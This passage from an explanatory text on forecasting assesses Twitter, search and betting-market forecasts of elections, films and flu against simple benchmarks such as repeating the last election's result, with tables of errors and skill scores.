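The next table gives the average errors in vote share, in percentage points, that Gayo-Avello compiled for six elections. The skill scores are calculated from those errors, and their benchmark is a forecast that repeats the result of the last vote.

| Election | Last vote repeated | Tweet counts | Skill | Sentiment | Skill |
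|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | −1.71 | 13.10 | −1.24 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | 0.56 | – | – |
| US races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | −0.93 | 7.58 | 0.14 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 0.11 | 3.67 | 0.41 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | −0.56 | – | – |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.16 |

Tweet counts were more accurate than the previous result in three elections and less accurate in three, falling furthest short in the United States. Sentiment did better, beating the benchmark three times out of four, but the Irish and Dutch sentiment models also used opinion polls, so those scores don't measure Twitter alone. In Germany, tweet counts beat the benchmark for every collection period that Jungherr and colleagues tried, as long as the count left out parties without seats in parliament.

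A forecast should at least beat a repeat of the last election's result. That benchmark can't account for a new party or a coalition that has split up, and in most democracies anyone can consult the polls instead. The German tweet counts had a skill of 0.56 against the previous election's result but were slightly less accurate than the polls. Gayo-Avello advised researchers to try the incumbency benchmark on earlier elections, and to treat a method that did not clearly beat it as an overcomplicated version of the same rule.

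The meaning of an accuracy figure can depend on an unstated benchmark. Gayo-Avello tested a word-list method against the votes that Twitter users declared on a website during the 2008 American election. The method was correct for 88.8 per cent of the users it labelled Obama voters, but for only 17.7 per cent of those it labelled McCain voters. Even the McCain figure was better than random labelling, so McCain's share of the declared votes must have been below 17.7 per cent. Labelling every user an Obama voter would therefore have been correct more than 82 per cent of the time.

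Candidates' own tweets added little to a forecast based on ordinary political information. Livne and colleagues predicted the winners of American races in 2010 with 81.5 per cent accuracy from facts such as party and incumbency. Adding the content of the tweets raised accuracy to 83.8 per cent, which removed about 12 per cent of the errors (a skill of 0.12).

### A Twitter forecast made before the vote

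Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *140 Characters to Victory?*, followed the advice to forecast an election before it happened. They collected 13.9 million tweets about British parties and their leaders between 28 November 2014 and 9 March 2015, two months before the general election. They discarded tweets that mentioned more than one of their search terms, scored the rest with a sentiment program, and treated each party's share of the positive sentiment as its share of the vote. They then applied each party's change in vote share since 2010 to every constituency.

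The forecast was a hung parliament, with 306 seats for Labour and 285 for the Conservatives. The Conservatives instead won a majority with 330 seats, and Labour won 232. The vote shares can be compared with the previous election's result.

| Party | 2010 result (%) | Twitter forecast (%) | 2015 result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1 | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Labour | 29.0 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| UKIP | 3.1 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
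| Liberal Democrat | 23.0 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 1.7 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Green | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The Twitter forecast had an average error of 5.1 points. Repeating the 2010 shares would have given an average error of 5.4 points, so the forecast's skill was about 0.07. It correctly predicted that the Liberal Democrats would collapse and that UKIP, which campaigned to leave the European Union, would rise sharply. But it was far too low for the Conservatives and put UKIP's vote at nearly twice its actual level. It did worse than the benchmark on seats, with errors totalling about 180 across the parties, compared with about 150 from assuming that every party would keep its 2010 seats.

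Burnap and colleagues recognised before the vote that their forecast of nine seats for the SNP was too low. The party won 56. Only about 1 per cent of tweets carried a precise location, so they spread the party's gains evenly across Britain, although it stands only in Scotland. They could also have checked their forecast that the SNP would win 9.2 per cent of the national vote against Scotland's share of that vote. Scotland casts less than a tenth of British votes, so the SNP would have needed almost every vote there.

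The polls also failed, putting the two main parties roughly level at about 34 per cent, but they were much closer on UKIP, at about 13 per cent. One election is too little evidence to show which approach is better, but because Burnap and colleagues published their method and numbers beforehand, the comparison does not depend on choices they made after the result.

### Later evidence on elections

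Two reviews by Skoric, Liu and Jaidka pooled many more studies. *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (2019) covered 45 studies of election results, which reported 161 errors with a mean of 4.47 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4.17. *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (2020) extended the search to 74 studies, including some that predicted opinion polls, and concluded that accuracy varied widely and was on average lower than that of traditional surveys.

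For vote shares, the average error in the later review was 4.8 points. Using the previous vote as the forecast gave an average error of 5.1 points across the six elections in Gayo-Avello's table. The reviews cover different elections, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but their similarity does not suggest that the social-media forecasts had much skill. The 4.8-point average is probably too low, because researchers are less likely to write up a failed prediction.

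The later review shows that ranking methods by R-squared can mislead. Studies that scored sentiment with machine learning had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 6.4 for those that used word lists, yet their average R-squared was lower (0.41 compared with 0.69). The two sets of figures came from different studies, and R-squared also depends on how widely the parties' results are spread. Methods that combined machine-learning sentiment with measures of how users interacted had the smallest errors, averaging 2.1 points, but that average is based on only 20 estimates.

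In *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026) reviewed 80 studies published from 2020 to early 2025. They allowed retrospective studies and found no standard procedure for validating a forecast. Mean absolute error was the most common measure, used in 27 studies, but 21 studies compared predictions with results without any numerical measure.

A model that picks the winner in 45 of 50 American states has an accuracy of 90 per cent. Predicting that each state would vote as it had in the previous election would have matched that score in 2020, when five states changed sides, and been right in 44 states in 2024, when six did. It would also have picked the wrong president both times. A useful test of a state-level model therefore looks at the few states that could plausibly change.

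Work on the 2024 election has the same difficulties:

- *GA-S³* (2025) describes a simulated social network with 51 artificial agents, each representing the population of a state or equivalent area. The agents reacted to campaign news, and the system combined their attitudes with the 2020 results to forecast each state. To show that the simulation adds anything, its forecasts have to beat the 2020 results on their own.
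- Budzynska and Gajewska (2024), in *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics*, measured how often social media users expressed trust or distrust in the candidates' characters. They saw a tight race and named Donald Trump as the winner, which was correct. A coin toss has an even chance of doing the same.
- *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) compared polls with prices on the betting market Polymarket from April 2024 to the election, and judged the market superior. The prices changed daily, but all of them concerned one outcome.

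Distinguishing between two forecasters who give similar probabilities takes a great many elections. Suppose a market gives one candidate a 60 per cent chance, a poll-based model gives 50 per cent, and the market is right. If each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), a researcher would need about 750 such elections for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the market.

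*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) has a better design, although it too appeared after the vote, and it adjusts polls instead of using social media. The researchers trained their models on the 2016 and 2020 elections, applied them to 2024 polls, and compared the forecasts with a simple average of the polls. The average is a suitable benchmark because a forecaster could have calculated it at the time without a model. The polls covered 44 states, which provides more outcomes than a single national result, but polling errors in one election tend to run in the same direction across states.

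### Cheap, early or useful in combination

A signal that predicts less accurately than the benchmark can still be useful. Goel concluded that the advantage of search data may lie less in accuracy than in low cost, speed and range of subjects. Google economists Choi and Varian similarly accepted in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* that search data may not improve forecasts dramatically, but maintained that the gains can still be economically significant.

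The choice of benchmark should reflect these advantages. HSX covers only films that its traders follow and removes a film's stock after four weeks in cinemas, whereas people keep tweeting about the film. For an obscure product with no prediction market and no sales history, the realistic alternative to counting posts may be a guess. Goel noted that searches could be valuable for tracking disease in countries with slow or patchy health reporting, even though they add little to American flu figures.

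A faster forecast is useful only if someone can act on it sooner. Goel and colleagues describe how the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference, but they suspect that most decisions don't require such a quick response. An early forecast also needs a benchmark from the same date. A studio planning its advertising a month before release should compare a forecast based on tweets with the HSX price from that day, not with the more accurate price just before the opening.

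Combining forecasts can help even when one is worse than the other, because their errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the squared error of their simple average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

HSX has a typical error of 0.65, and the model based on screens and searches has a typical error of 0.69. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 0.58, which is 11 per cent lower than that of HSX alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the typical error is 0.65 and combining the forecasts gains nothing. The benefit of adding the weaker forecast depends on whether it contains different information, which its accuracy alone doesn't show.

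Later flu models support combining search data with past flu levels. Doornik found that a model using past flu levels and the calendar forecast about as well as an improved version of Google's search model. Adding search data improved the calendar model, and pooling forecasts was better still. *ARGO*, described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combines searches with recent CDC reports and seasonal patterns from earlier years. It re-estimates its coefficients on a moving two-year window to follow changes in how people search. In film forecasting, adding Twitter data similarly improved Lehrer and Xie's regressions, as long as they had enough films to estimate the extra coefficients.

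Asur and Huberman had tweets and HSX prices for their films but reported no model that combined them. The simplest such model would add the average tweet-rate to the last HSX price before release. With 24 films, estimating that extra coefficient raises the expected squared error on new films by about 5 per cent, so the tweet-rate would have to explain more than that share of the variance left unexplained by the HSX price to improve the forecast.
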